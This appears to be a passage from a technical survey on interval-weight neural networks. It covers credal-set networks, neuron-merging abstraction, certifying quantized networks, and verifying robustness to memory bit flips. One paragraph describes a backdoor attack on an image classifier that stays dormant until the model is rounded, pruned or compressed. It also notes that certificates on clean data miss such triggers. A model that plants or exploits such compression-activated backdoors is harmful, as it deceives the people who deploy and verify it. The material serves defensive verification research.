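Classification needs a different design because its labels give the right class probability 1 and the others probability 0. Ranges trained to contain such labels can collapse to single points, as Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues (2024) point out in *CreINNs*. Their credal-set interval neural networks (CreINNs) predict a lower and an upper probability for each class. All the distributions within these limits form a credal set, a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members.

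A credal set can separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data, which remains however many examples we collect. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the right model, which more examples can reduce. The probability of heads is exactly 0.5 for a coin known to be fair, but it could be anything from 0 to 1 for a coin nobody has examined.

A CreINN first computes an interval for each class's score. Applying the ordinary softmax to the lower ends and then to the upper ends doesn't work. In an example by Wang and colleagues, three classes have scores in [0, 1], [−1, 0] and [1, 3]. The lower ends give the first class a probability of 0.24 and the upper ends give it 0.11, so the supposed upper bound is below the lower one. Their Interval SoftMax instead varies one score at a time and holds the others at their midpoints m_j. If class k's score lies in [l_k,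 u_k], its lower probability is

exp(l_k) / ( exp(l_k) + Σ_{j≠k} exp(m_j) ),

and replacing l_k with u_k gives the upper one. In the example, after removing values that no distribution in the set can reach, the three probabilities lie in [0.11, 0.25], [0.04, 0.10] and [0.65, 0.85].

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the classes. The most even distribution in this credal set has an entropy of 1.24 bits, which is the total uncertainty. The least even one has 0.73 bits, which is the aleatoric part. The difference of 0.51 bits is the epistemic uncertainty, which is zero when the intervals have no width.

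Networks in the weight box can predict probabilities outside these intervals, although Wang and colleagues state otherwise. Their proof doesn't cover these cases because it also holds the other scores at their midpoints. Scores of 0, 0 and 3 all lie within the example's intervals, yet they give the first class a probability of 0.045, well below its lower bound of 0.11. A sound calculation would set the other scores to their upper ends for the lower bound and to their lower ends for the upper bound, which gives [0.045, 0.47], an interval three times as wide. The interval batch normalization that keeps the ranges from growing too wide in deep networks also breaks containment, because it rescales midpoints and widths separately and can turn an interval of nonzero width into a point. A CreINN's output is therefore an estimate of uncertainty and can't serve as a certificate.

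Training does not enforce coverage either. It applies the usual classification loss to one distribution from the credal set, chosen by moving the same fraction of the way from the lower to the upper bound for every class. With two classes, this is the midpoint of the probability interval. Widening the score interval around a fixed centre then lowers the loss on examples the network gets wrong and raises it on examples it gets right. The learned widths therefore reflect mistakes on the training data, and the loss does not make them grow for unfamiliar inputs.

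Nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty of a prediction, so researchers compare methods on substitute tasks. Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10 and checked whether images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, received higher epistemic uncertainty. The detection score in the table is the probability that a random SVHN image receives higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR10 image, so guessing scores 0.5.

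| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | Detection score | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.4% | – | 1 |
| CreINN | 84.2% | 0.727 | 4.6 |
| Variational Bayesian, Flipout | 74.4% | 0.702 | 133 |
| Variational Bayesian, local reparameterization | 73.1% | 0.703 | 120 |
| Function-space Bayesian | 79.7% | 0.725 | 8.6 |
| Laplace bridge | 85.7% | 0.745 | 1.4 |
| Ten ordinary networks | 85.2% | 0.783 | – |
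| Five CreINNs | 87.3% | 0.791 | – |
| Five function-space Bayesian networks | 81.1% | 0.845 | – |
| Five Laplace bridge networks | 89.1% | 0.838 | – |

A single CreINN did slightly better than the two variational Bayesian networks and ran more than 25 times as fast. But the Laplace bridge, a Bayesian addition to an ordinary trained network that takes little compute, had better averages in all three columns. Five CreINNs have about as many parameters as ten ordinary networks and nearly the same detection scores. The CreINNs scored clearly higher only when total uncertainty was used instead of epistemic uncertainty (0.895 against 0.796). On chest X-rays, setting aside the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised accuracy less for the CreINN ensemble than for the ordinary one.

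Wang and colleagues suggest that their results come mainly from using credal sets instead of distributions. A later study with the same first author, *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on this. It represented the same predictions from the same model both as a distribution and as a credal set. Across 14 benchmarks and six models, neither representation was consistently better, and the result depended on the formula used to measure uncertainty.

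*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still describes CreINNs as more efficient than ensembles of ordinary networks and comparable to them, particularly on smaller datasets. *Epistemic Wrapping for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) instead derives interval weights from a modified Bayesian posterior. Credal deep ensembles don't use interval weights, and their networks are trained to output the lower and upper probabilities directly. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), credal deep ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs better than standard ensembles.

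### Merging neurons to shrink a network

Interval weights can also help verify a large network with fixed weights. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, merge groups of neurons within each layer to get a smaller network with interval weights. The smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original.

Suppose two hidden neurons both have the value 1 and feed the output with weights of 1, so the output is 2. If they merge into one neuron with value 1, its weight must be 2 to give the same output. In general, merging n neurons with outgoing weights w_1, …, w_n gives the interval [n · min w_i, n · max w_i]. If the receiving neurons merge as well, the interval has to cover the weights into all of them. For example, if the four weights between two pairs of neurons are 7, 10, 8 and 11, merging each pair gives [14, 22].

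The proof replaces the merged neurons' values v_i with their average v̄. Some weight w in the interval satisfies Σ w_i v_i = w v̄, though different inputs may need different values of w. The proof requires the v_i to be nonnegative, which the ReLU ensures. Values of 1 and −1, for example, average to zero, so no weight could recover their contribution. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal expected the method to extend easily to other activation functions, but *Abstract Neural Networks* (2020) shows that their proof is specific to ReLU and intervals, and gives exact conditions for other activations.

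Nonnegative values also simplify the optimization. An interval weight [l, u] times a hidden value x ≥ 0 lies between lx and ux, so a mixed-integer program can describe the small network without bilinear terms. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tried this on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The solver never finished on the original network, but it did on smaller versions made by merging neurons at random. Keeping more neurons gave tighter bounds but took much longer. With the fewest neurons, the upper bound varied by a factor of two depending on which ones they merged.

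*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons that have similar ranges over the inputs in question. In its example, three neurons have ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5. The method replaces their contribution with the interval [−0.55, −0.45], which it adds to the next neuron's bias.

### Containing the outputs and covering the truth

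A merged network's range contains everything the original network can output, as verification requires, but the original network may still be wrong. Similarly, the range for any weight box contains the outputs of every network in the box, but those networks may all be wrong. Suppose the true function is y = x², and data near x = 1 have led to the model wx with w in [0.9, 1.1]. At x = 1 the range is [0.9, 1.1], which contains the true value, 1. At x = 3 the exact range is [2.7, 3.3], but the true value is 9, so every model in the box is wrong there.

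In the CT experiment, the ranges contained the network's own prediction for every pixel but missed the true value for 24% of pixels. *Metric-Guided Conformal Bounds for Probabilistic Image Reconstruction* describes the same problem with randomising a reconstruction network's inputs or parameters. The resulting images may not include every possible solution, and they probably understate the uncertainty from gaps in the training data.

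Interval regression covers every training point by construction but has no coverage guarantee for new points, and CreINNs have no coverage guarantee at all. Oala and colleagues do prove a bound on how often the range covers the target. At the minimum of their loss, raising U slightly must reduce the penalty for misses by as much as it increases the penalty for width. Targets therefore exceed U by β/2 on average, counting those that don't exceed it as zero. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a target lies more than λβ above U is at most this average divided by λβ, which is (β/2)/(λβ) = 1/(2λ). The same bound holds below L, so a range widened by λβ at each end covers the target with a probability of at least 1 − 1/λ.

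The theorem assumes that training has reached such a minimum and that new cases come from the training distribution. It gives no information about the original, unwidened range. The 2020 paper states the bound for each input, but the derivation establishes it only on average over inputs, so a 90% guarantee would allow the range to miss every time on a tenth of them.

The guarantee is weak even when its assumptions hold. Coverage of 90% requires λ = 10, and Oala and colleagues recommend a β close to the network's mean absolute error. But even without interval weights, Markov's inequality applied directly to the error implies that the original prediction lies within ten mean absolute errors of the target at least 90% of the time.

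Conformal prediction gives a more useful guarantee. It uses held-out data to measure how much the ranges must widen to cover slightly more than 90% of the targets, and widens new ranges by the same amount. A new range then covers its target with a probability of at least 90% if the new case and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent cases from one distribution are always exchangeable. Oala and colleagues dismiss the method, arguing that exchangeability rarely holds in practice, but their own theorem also fails if the distribution changes. The two methods can be combined. The held-out data then provide the guarantee, and the interval weights only determine where the range is wide or narrow.

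## Quantization: certifying a network before its weights are rounded

Engineers usually round a network's weights before putting it on a phone or sensor, because short integers need less memory and energy than 32-bit floating-point numbers. This rounding is called quantization. The rounding rule determines how far each weight can move, so it gives a weight box with known limits.

### The rounding step and the box

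Uniform quantization divides a number x by a step s, rounds the result to the nearest integer and stores that integer. The network then computes with s times the integer. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) gives an example in which a step of 0.1 turns 3.75 into 3.8. The rounding error is at most half a step. Clipping can cause a larger error, because the integers have a limited range and any number beyond it is replaced by the nearest available value. In the same example, the largest available value is 24.5, so 30 becomes 24.5.

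With b bits, a symmetric scheme has 2^(b−1) − 1 positive levels. If the largest weight in a layer is 1 and the top level represents it exactly, the step between levels is 1/127 at 8 bits and 1/7 at 4 bits. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, which is about 0.004 at 8 bits and 0.071 at 4 bits. The weight box extends this far to either side of each weight. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen space the levels slightly differently, which makes the 4-bit figure 0.067.

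In the six-weight network of the first worked example, the largest weight in each layer is 1, and the certificate holds for errors below 0.111. Rounding to 8 or 4 bits keeps the errors below that limit, so the prediction survives. At 3 bits the rounding error can reach half a step, or 0.167, and the certificate fails, but the rounded network still gives the right sign. Only the weight 0.5 lies off the 3-bit grid, and the output is 0.67 or 1.33 depending on which way it rounds.

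A box that lets each weight move by at most half a step is too small for some schemes. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two nearest levels at random, so it can move a weight by almost a full step. A scheme that clips weights at 0.8 to get finer steps moves a weight of 1 by 0.2. A certificate is valid for these schemes only if its box includes these errors.

### Bounding every rounded copy at once

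Testing a rounded network can't guarantee its safety because the tests aren't exhaustive, as Murthy, Das and Islam (2019) point out in *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization*. They propose measuring robustness to rounding with a logical constraint solver instead.

Dang, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks*, bound the largest gap, over a finite dataset, between a network's output and the output of any quantized version. A maximum quantization diameter, ε, limits how far rounding may move each value. The bound covers rounding of the inputs and activations as well as the weights, and it holds for every rounding scheme within the limit. Because uncertain weights multiply uncertain activations, Dang and colleagues write the search for the largest gap as a bilinear optimization problem and compute provable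 bounds from it.

In the six-weight network, weight errors of up to δ can change the output by up to 9δ, which is 0.64 at 4 bits. Suppose the hidden values are also stored in 4 bits, on a grid from 0 to 3 with a step of 0.2. Rounding can then shift each hidden value by up to another 0.1, which raises the largest possible change in the output to 0.84. The original output is 1, so the output is still certain to stay positive.

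Larger networks are harder to certify because many small errors can add up. The pixel values of an average MNIST image, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, sum to about 100. A neuron that reads the whole image can therefore shift by up to 0.4 if every weight is off by 0.004, and by up to 7 if every weight is off by 0.071. The shift reaches 7 only if all the errors have the same sign. Independent, random 4-bit errors would typically shift the neuron by only about 0.4, but a bound over all rounding schemes has to allow for 7.

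Dang and colleagues therefore also developed a fast version based on IBP that runs during training. The loss depends on the worst outputs in the interval as well as the ordinary ones, so gradient descent moves towards weights that give good predictions throughout the surrounding box. It can do this by widening the margins between class scores or by keeping activations small, since each weight error is multiplied by an activation.

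They tested various architectures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR10, and obtained non-trivial bounds on guaranteed accuracy for several of them. Robust training significantly improved robustness to quantization. Guaranteed accuracy is the certified accuracy defined earlier, so any single rounded copy of a network may be much more accurate.

### Comparing a network with one rounded copy

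Once an engineer has chosen a rounding scheme, the rounded weights are known, so the weight box is unnecessary. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) checks whether the outputs of a network and its rounded copy differ by less than a given amount for every input in a region. In the paper's small 4-bit example, with nine inputs in the region, the largest difference is 0.067, compared with 0.044 if only the weights are rounded. Methods that ignore the rounding of activations would therefore understate the error.

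QEBVerif first computes an interval for the difference between each neuron and its rounded counterpart, layer by layer. Bounding the two networks separately and subtracting would give much looser intervals, because it would ignore that both networks receive the same input. If the difference intervals are too wide to prove the property, QEBVerif describes both networks exactly in a mixed-integer program, which makes the method complete. Zhang and colleagues tested it on networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, rounded to between 4 and 10 bits, and the exact stage proved many cases that the intervals couldn't.

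*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) replaces the first stage with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a center plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each between −1 and 1. Neurons can share noise terms, so zonotopes preserve some of the relations between neurons that intervals lose. Rounding and clipping together add only one new noise term per neuron.

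On collision-avoidance networks, for the two smallest input regions, a version with extra linear constraints gave on average error bounds 70–85% narrower than QEBVerif's more precise first stage, in 65–80% less time. QEBVerif's bounds were tighter for larger regions. A version without the constraints was nearly 300 times as fast as QEBVerif.

### Attacks on a network that is already rounded

Rounding can make a network vulnerable to small input changes even if the original was verified. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) therefore certifies the rounded network itself, where the weights are exact integers and only the input varies. The method propagates an interval through each layer, then rounds and clips both ends exactly as the network would. Like the ReLU, these operations preserve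 order, so the interval remains valid.

If the bounds are inconclusive, the method searches for an input that changes the prediction. If it finds none, it splits the input region in two and does the same on each half. A rounded network has only finitely many possible inputs, so the splitting must end and the procedure is complete. Interval methods for networks that compute with real numbers don't have this guarantee.

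Lechner and colleagues trained 8-bit networks against these bounds. The table shows the share of test images that each network provably classifies correctly when every pixel may change by up to the stated number of brightness levels.

| Dataset | No change | ±1 level | ±4 levels | Best earlier result, ±4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 53% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% | 36% |
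| CIFAR-10, strong weight decay | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10, weak weight decay | 83.1% | 0% | 0% | – |

Most of the gain came from training. On Fashion-MNIST at ±4 levels, splitting the region reduced the share of undecided images only from 19.2% to 18.5%, with a limit of 20 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, the networks were accurate or certifiable, but not both. Lechner and colleagues traced this to clipping. The ends of the intervals often reach the limits of the 8-bit range even when the ordinary activations don't, and the gradient there is zero, so training can't improve the bound.

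### Correcting disagreements

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept that the rounded network will sometimes disagree with the original, and find the inputs on which this might happen. For each class c, they compute the highest confidence (the top score's lead over the next one) with which the rounded network can predict c when the original predicts another class. If the rounded network predicts c with confidence above this threshold, the original must also predict c. Computing the threshold requires a mixed-integer program over all possible inputs, with a time limit of an hour and a half, but checking a prediction against it takes almost no computation.

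If a prediction falls below the threshold, the system repeats the calculation with more bits, going from 8 to 12 to 16 and finally to the original network. The answer therefore always matches the original network's. The computation needed for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. The last column of the table gives the number of bits at which a single network would need as much computation as the whole sequence. All these networks have two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The census network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.

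| Dataset | Starting bits | Test inputs where the networks agree | Test inputs guaranteed to agree | Equivalent bits with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 8 | 98.69% | 64.05% | 10.9 |
| Census | 12 | 99.94% | 96.27% | 12.4 |
| Census | 16 | 99.99% | 99.67% | 16.1 |
| MNIST | 8 | 98.66% | 13.95% | 14.6 |
| MNIST | 12 | 99.91% | 90.98% | 13.3 |
| MNIST | 16 | 99.99% | 99.42% | 16.1 |

On MNIST, the 8-bit network agrees with the original on nearly 99% of test images, but the threshold guarantees agreement for only 14%. The system therefore repeats most calculations, and starting with 12 bits takes less computation than starting with 8. Across all the networks and settings, correction still reduced the computation needed for multiplication by a factor of 3.8 on average compared with the original network, while reproducing all of the original's answers, including its mistakes.

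### When to cover every rounding scheme

An engineer who has fixed the scheme should certify that one rounded copy, since a bound over all schemes can fail to certify it even when it is safe, as in the 3-bit example. The wider bound is useful when the scheme is still unknown. A developer may publish a network that others will round for different chips, or an engineer may want to try several schemes without a new proof for each. Checking every possible copy separately isn't feasible, because the small image classifier with 101,770 weights and biases has 2^101,770 copies if each parameter can round up or down. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) also notes that a verifier for one compiled network can't by itself establish a limit for a whole family of quantization choices.

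Another reason to consider a wider bound is that a developer may be dishonest. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, describe earlier attacks in which a network behaves normally until someone rounds or prunes it. They produced the same effect with low-rank approximation, which replaces a weight matrix with a simpler one. Before compression, one of their CIFAR-10 classifiers put 10% of images marked with a white square into the attacker's chosen class. After compression, it put 96% of them there, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at about 85%.

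A certificate over all rounding schemes guarantees that rounding won't change the network's predictions, but only on the inputs the certificate covers. Dang and colleagues' guarantee applies to a finite dataset, which is unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger. Certifying clean test images therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor that rounding activates.

### Limits on the total weight change

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists rounding, memory faults and variation between analog devices as causes of weight errors. Some certificates cover all these causes because they hold for any weight change up to a given size. In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng and colleagues (2020) computed a region of safe weight changes and used it to design a rounding scheme, which generalized better than schemes that ignore weight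 perturbations during training. Tsai and colleagues (2021) bounded how far the margin between two classes can move when several layers change together, and derived a training loss from the bound.

The simplest bounds multiply the sizes of the weight matrices. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) derives one which, for a network without biases, limits the change in any output to

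‖x‖ · Σ_ℓ ( ∏_{k>ℓ} ‖W_k‖ ) · ‖W_ℓ − W′_ℓ‖ · ( ∏_{k<ℓ} ‖W′_k‖ ).

Here W_ℓ and W′_ℓ are the original and changed weights of layer ℓ, ‖x‖ is the largest absolute value in the input, and ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. For the six-weight network, the bound is 16δ + 8δ², while the true worst change is 9δ. The bound certifies the prediction for errors up to about 0.06, which is enough for 8 bits but not for 4. The products also tend to grow exponentially with depth.

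Evans and Tanner derive an exact formula for the smallest change to one layer's weights that makes the network produce a given output for one input. They first work out how the layer's output would have to change, which requires the later layers to be invertible near that point. They then divide the size of this change by the size of the layer's input z. In the last layer, closing a margin γ between two classes requires a weight change of at least γ/(√2‖z‖), where sizes are now square roots of sums of squares. For a margin of 2 and an input of size 10, this is 0.14.

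The formula was tested on a five-layer network by retraining one layer at a time to change a prediction while keeping the weight change small. No successful change was below the formula's minimum. The smallest was 0.110, compared with a minimum of 0.104.

For changes to several layers, they prove a looser bound, which says that no prediction can change unless

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖,

where ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the total weight change and L is the greatest rate at which the outputs can change with the weights. For one image and a ResNet18 network, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so changes smaller than 0.0032 should be harmless. When Evans and Tanner removed 16% of the weights, the change was 0.073, more than 20 times this threshold, but the prediction stayed the same. It changed at 17%.

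Such a threshold doesn't help much with rounding, which changes every weight slightly. A ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, and if all of them moved by the same amount, the Euclidean norm of the change would be more than 3,000 times the change to each weight. To keep the norm below 0.0032, each weight could move by only about a millionth, which would require about 20 bits per weight if the largest weight is 1. Evans and Tanner also estimate L at the trained weights, and it may be larger elsewhere in the region, so 0.0032 only estimates the safe limit and doesn't prove that smaller changes are harmless.

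## Bit flips: proving that corrupted memory cannot change a prediction

Rounding changes every weight slightly, while a memory fault affects very few weights but can change them by a large amount. Radiation, a hardware defect, or an attacker who disturbs the memory electrically can flip a stored bit. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) distinguishes random hardware faults from attacks that target specific weights. A certificate that covers the worst choice of bits covers both, as long as no more bits flip than it allows for.

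The size of the change depends on which bit flips. Computers usually store signed integers in two's complement, where the top bit of an 8-bit number counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32 and so on down to 1. If the top bit of 85 flips from 0 to 1, the number becomes 85 − 128 = −43. The quantization step used earlier maps the largest weight in a layer to 127, so flipping the top bit changes any weight by 128 steps. This is slightly more than the size of the layer's largest weight and 256 times the largest rounding error. Floating-point weights can change far more. For example, flipping one exponent bit turns 0.078125 into about 2.7 × 10³⁷.

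### The fault model

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, introduced BFAVerifier, which tries to prove that no such fault can change a prediction. Their fault model has two limits: at most m parameters change, and at most n bits flip in each. If a network has K parameters of Q bits, the number of ways to corrupt m of them is

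C(K, m) · [ C(Q, 1) + … + C(Q, n) ]^m,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The small image classifier with 101,770 weights and biases, stored in 8 bits, has 814,160 corrupted versions with a single flip. If up to four bits of one parameter can flip, it has 16.5 million.

BFAVerifier sets m to 1 by default. Zhang and colleagues argue that flipping several chosen bits is difficult in practice, and point out that one earlier attack needed only one critical flip on average. The certificate guarantees that the network predicts the same class for every input in a region, such as all images close to a given one, under every allowed fault. These faults can affect weights and biases, but not activations or arithmetic.

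### From flipped bits to intervals

BFAVerifier takes one parameter at a time and covers all its possible values at once, rather than verifying each corrupted network separately. This gives one weight box per parameter, with nonzero width only in that parameter's direction. A single box with every parameter uncertain would contain all these networks, but it would almost never give a certificate because it would also contain networks in which every weight is corrupt.

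Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 4-bit weight with the value −1, whose bits are 1111. One flip turns it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. The weight multiplies a hidden value of 1, and the step is 1/7, so the second class has a score of −0.14. The first class wins with a score of 0. The smallest interval containing the four corrupted values is [−5, 7], which puts the second score in [−0.71, 1], so the test fails. Splitting the interval by sign gives [−5, −2] and the single value 7. The negative part keeps the second score below zero, so one calculation proves that three of the four flips cannot change the prediction. At 7 the second score is 1, so flipping the sign bit does change the prediction.

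For deeper networks and whole regions of inputs, BFAVerifier computes its bounds with SymPoly. This method extends DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds like CROWN's. SymPoly adds a rule for an uncertain weight times a ReLU. If the ReLU's output lies between a lower line A and an upper line B, and the weight lies in [l, u], then the product lies between

- lA and uB if the weight can't be negative,
- lB and uA if it can't be positive,
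- lB and uB if it can have either sign.

When the sign is unknown, both bounds depend only on the upper line, so the information in the lower line is lost. The same weakness appears when an uncertain weight multiplies an input. Suppose the weight and input both lie in [−1, 1]. The product must be 0 when the input is 0, but the tightest pair of straight lines allows anything from −1 to 1 there. Splitting the weight interval into [−1, 0] and [0, 1] narrows this range to −0.5 to 0.5 for each half.

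BFAVerifier therefore always splits at zero first. If a part still fails, it splits that part at the midpoint, shrinks each piece to the range of corrupted values it contains, and tries again. For the 8-bit weight 85, one flip can give −43, 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93 or 117. The first split gives −43 alone and [21, 117]. The next gives [21, 69] and [81, 117], which leaves out the values between 69 and 81 that no single flip can produce. In the worst case, BFAVerifier splits down to single values and checks every flip separately.

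### The exact stage

Even a single value may fail the test only because the bounds on the neurons are loose. BFAVerifier collects the parameters it couldn't clear and puts them all into one mixed-integer program. For a weight w with possible corrupted values w₁, …, w_R, the program uses

w + (w₁ − w)δ₁ + … + (w_R − w)δ_R,

where each δ is 0 or 1, and exactly one δ among all the collected parameters equals 1. Further constraints describe the network, the input region and a wrong prediction. Any solution is a working attack, and if there is none, the network is safe.

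Such a program can't normally express the bilinear terms that uncertain weights create, but it can here because each δ is either 0 or 1, and the McCormick inequalities are exact at those values. BFAVerifier is therefore complete for ReLU networks. For sigmoid and tanh, the program would have to approximate the smooth curve, so Zhang and colleagues use only the first stage, which is sound but incomplete.

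### What the experiments found

The first experiment compared the interval stage with separate checks of every flip. It used 28 MNIST networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, 4-bit or 8-bit weights, and up to one, two or four flips in one parameter. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 weights and up to 100 biases from each layer. At 8 bits, the separate checks took 488 GPU hours and the interval stage took 15, about 30 times faster. At 4 bits, where there are fewer flips to check, the interval stage was five times faster. It lost no measurable share of the proofs that the separate checks found, and it proved up to 0.11% more of the parameters safe. Without the midpoint splits, it would have lost proofs for up to 0.59% of parameters.

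At 8 bits, the interval stage proved 99% of the sampled parameters safe against one flip when the image was fixed. With up to four flips and pixel changes of up to four brightness levels, it proved 95% safe. But a whole network is safe only if every parameter is. The next table shows the results when any parameter could fail. Each case, meaning one network with one input region and one limit on the number of flips, had a time limit of one hour.

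| Networks | Cases | Proved by intervals | Proved by exact solver | Dangerous flip found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), 300 hidden neurons | 165 | 11 (7%) | 3 (2%) | 133 (81%) | 18 (11%) |
| MNIST, 30–250 hidden neurons, 8 bits, one flip, fixed image | 120 | 47 (39%) | 4 (3%) | 69 (58%) | 0 |
| MNIST, 300 and 500 hidden neurons, all settings | 720 | 592 (82%) | 20 (3%) | 20 (3%) | 88 (12%) |

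The exact solver proves few cases safe and is mainly useful for showing that most of the remaining failures on small networks are real. On the small MNIST networks, it settled all 73 cases that reached it, in less than a second on average. On the two larger ones, it settled only 40 of 128 within the hour.

In all the collision-avoidance cases, the property held before any bit flipped, but corrupting a single parameter could break it in four out of five. Few parameters are dangerous, though. Depending on the property, the interval stage cleared between 98.0% and 99.9% of the parameters on average. These networks have about 13,000 parameters, so between about 13 and 270 remain. An engineer can protect only those, for example with error-correcting memory. They were more common in the early layers of the collision-avoidance networks but in the middle layers of the small MNIST networks, so protecting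 the same layer in every network wouldn't work.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger networks resist flips better, but the small MNIST networks don't fit this pattern well. With five layers of 30 neurons, all 20 cases were safe, but with five layers of 50, all 20 had a dangerous flip. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that fewer bits make a network more robust, but the share of sampled parameters that were proved safe against one flip was slightly lower at 4 bits than at 8 (98.6% against 99.0%).

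The networks checked in full have at most 500 hidden neurons and 130,000 parameters. The largest network has six million parameters, but the experiment checked only about 1,100, too few to certify it. Checking every parameter of the two MNIST networks in the last row took 12 to 34 minutes per case. At the same speed per parameter, checking six million would take at least ten hours, and each check is slower in a larger network.

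### Several faults at once

A network that survives any single fault may still fail after two. Suppose a score is the sum of three inputs, minus 1. Each input is 1 and has a weight of 1, so the score is 2. If each weight is stored as the 8-bit integer 127, the worst single flip changes that integer to −1, which represents a weight of about −0.01. The score falls to 0.99, which is still positive. The same flip in two weights lowers the score to −0.02.

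How much this matters depends on the error rate. The small image classifier takes up 814,160 bits. If each bit fails independently with a probability of one in a million, the chance that two or more flip is 20%, and they would almost always be in different parameters. At an error rate of one in a hundred million, the chance is about one in 30,000.

SymPoly can handle several uncertain weights together, but BFAVerifier would have to check each of the small classifier's 5.2 billion pairs of parameters. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to group the pairs efficiently. They also exclude faults in activations, which some hardware attacks cause.

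*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) lets many weights vary at once, each within its own interval. It represents a layer's possible outputs as a star set, which is a center plus a linear combination of fixed directions whose coefficients satisfy linear constraints. If the layer's input z is fixed, its output Wz + b is linear in the weights, so each uncertain weight adds one direction and the star set is exact. If weights in several layers are uncertain, the set becomes an over-approximation.

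ModelStar also handles convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. It verified up to 60% more test images than earlier bounds did, including the bounds from *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*. The verification tool *NNV3* (2026) includes ModelStar and lets the inputs vary at the same time. The method suits analog chips, where every weight may drift slightly. For bit flips, though, intervals wide enough to cover a sign flip in any one weight would also allow all the weights to flip at once.

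### How hard exact verification is

Zhang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a successful bit-flip attack exists is NP-complete, as is verification with fixed weights. Finding an attack may take very long, but checking a proposed one is quick because it only requires flipping the listed bits, running the network on the given input and looking at the output.

The problem is harder when weights can take any value in an interval. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that deciding whether some network in a weight box can reach an unsafe output is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Researchers generally believe ∃ℝ-complete problems are harder than any problem in NP. The result holds even for networks without activation functions, although linear programming can verify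 such a network when its weights are fixed, because it is then a linear function.

A small example shows why the problem is hard. A network has input 1 and two weights, p and q, that can each take any value in [0.5, 2]. It outputs p, q and pq, and its output is unsafe if q = 2p and pq = 1. The only unsafe weights in this range are p = 1/√2 and q = √2. Both are irrational, so the attack can't be written down as a list of fractions for someone to check. The proof builds a network of this kind for any system of equations of the forms x + y = z and xy = 1.

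Narrower boxes don't remove the difficulty. The theorem still holds if every interval shrinks in proportion to any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of parameters. But the construction needs shared weights, because the example network uses q twice, once to output q and once to form pq. Convolutional layers share weights in this way. The difficulty is unknown for networks that use each weight only once, and also for the case where only one weight is uncertain.

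BFAVerifier's exact stage therefore can't simply replace its list of corrupted values with a continuous interval. No mixed-integer program of reasonable size can express the general problem unless ∃ℝ equals NP. The theorem matters most for analog hardware, because digital memory holds one of finitely many values. A verifier for analog hardware can still split intervals and bound each piece, but it may never decide a borderline case.

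*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, in the worst case, verification remains hard even after small random errors destroy any exact coincidences between weights. An adversary chooses a network, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 is then added to every weight and bias. The verifier has to analyze the resulting fixed network over a box of inputs. No sound and complete verifier can do this in polynomial time on average for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently, which few researchers believe. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

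The proof turns a logical formula with k clauses into a network with four ReLUs per clause. The network's highest output is (k − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false. Distinguishing formulas with u = 0 from those with u of at least k/10 is NP-hard. Their highest outputs differ by at least k/30, so a threshold halfway between them has a margin of at least k/60, or about 0.017k, on each side. The noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009k on average, and the right answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−k/8). The theorem is about networks built to be hard, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks usually are.

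## InterContiNet and HINT: learning new tasks without leaving the safe weights

Rounding and memory faults change weights within limits that an engineer can work out beforehand, but further training has no such limits. For a certificate to remain valid after further training, the designer must choose a weight box and keep the weights inside it throughout that training.

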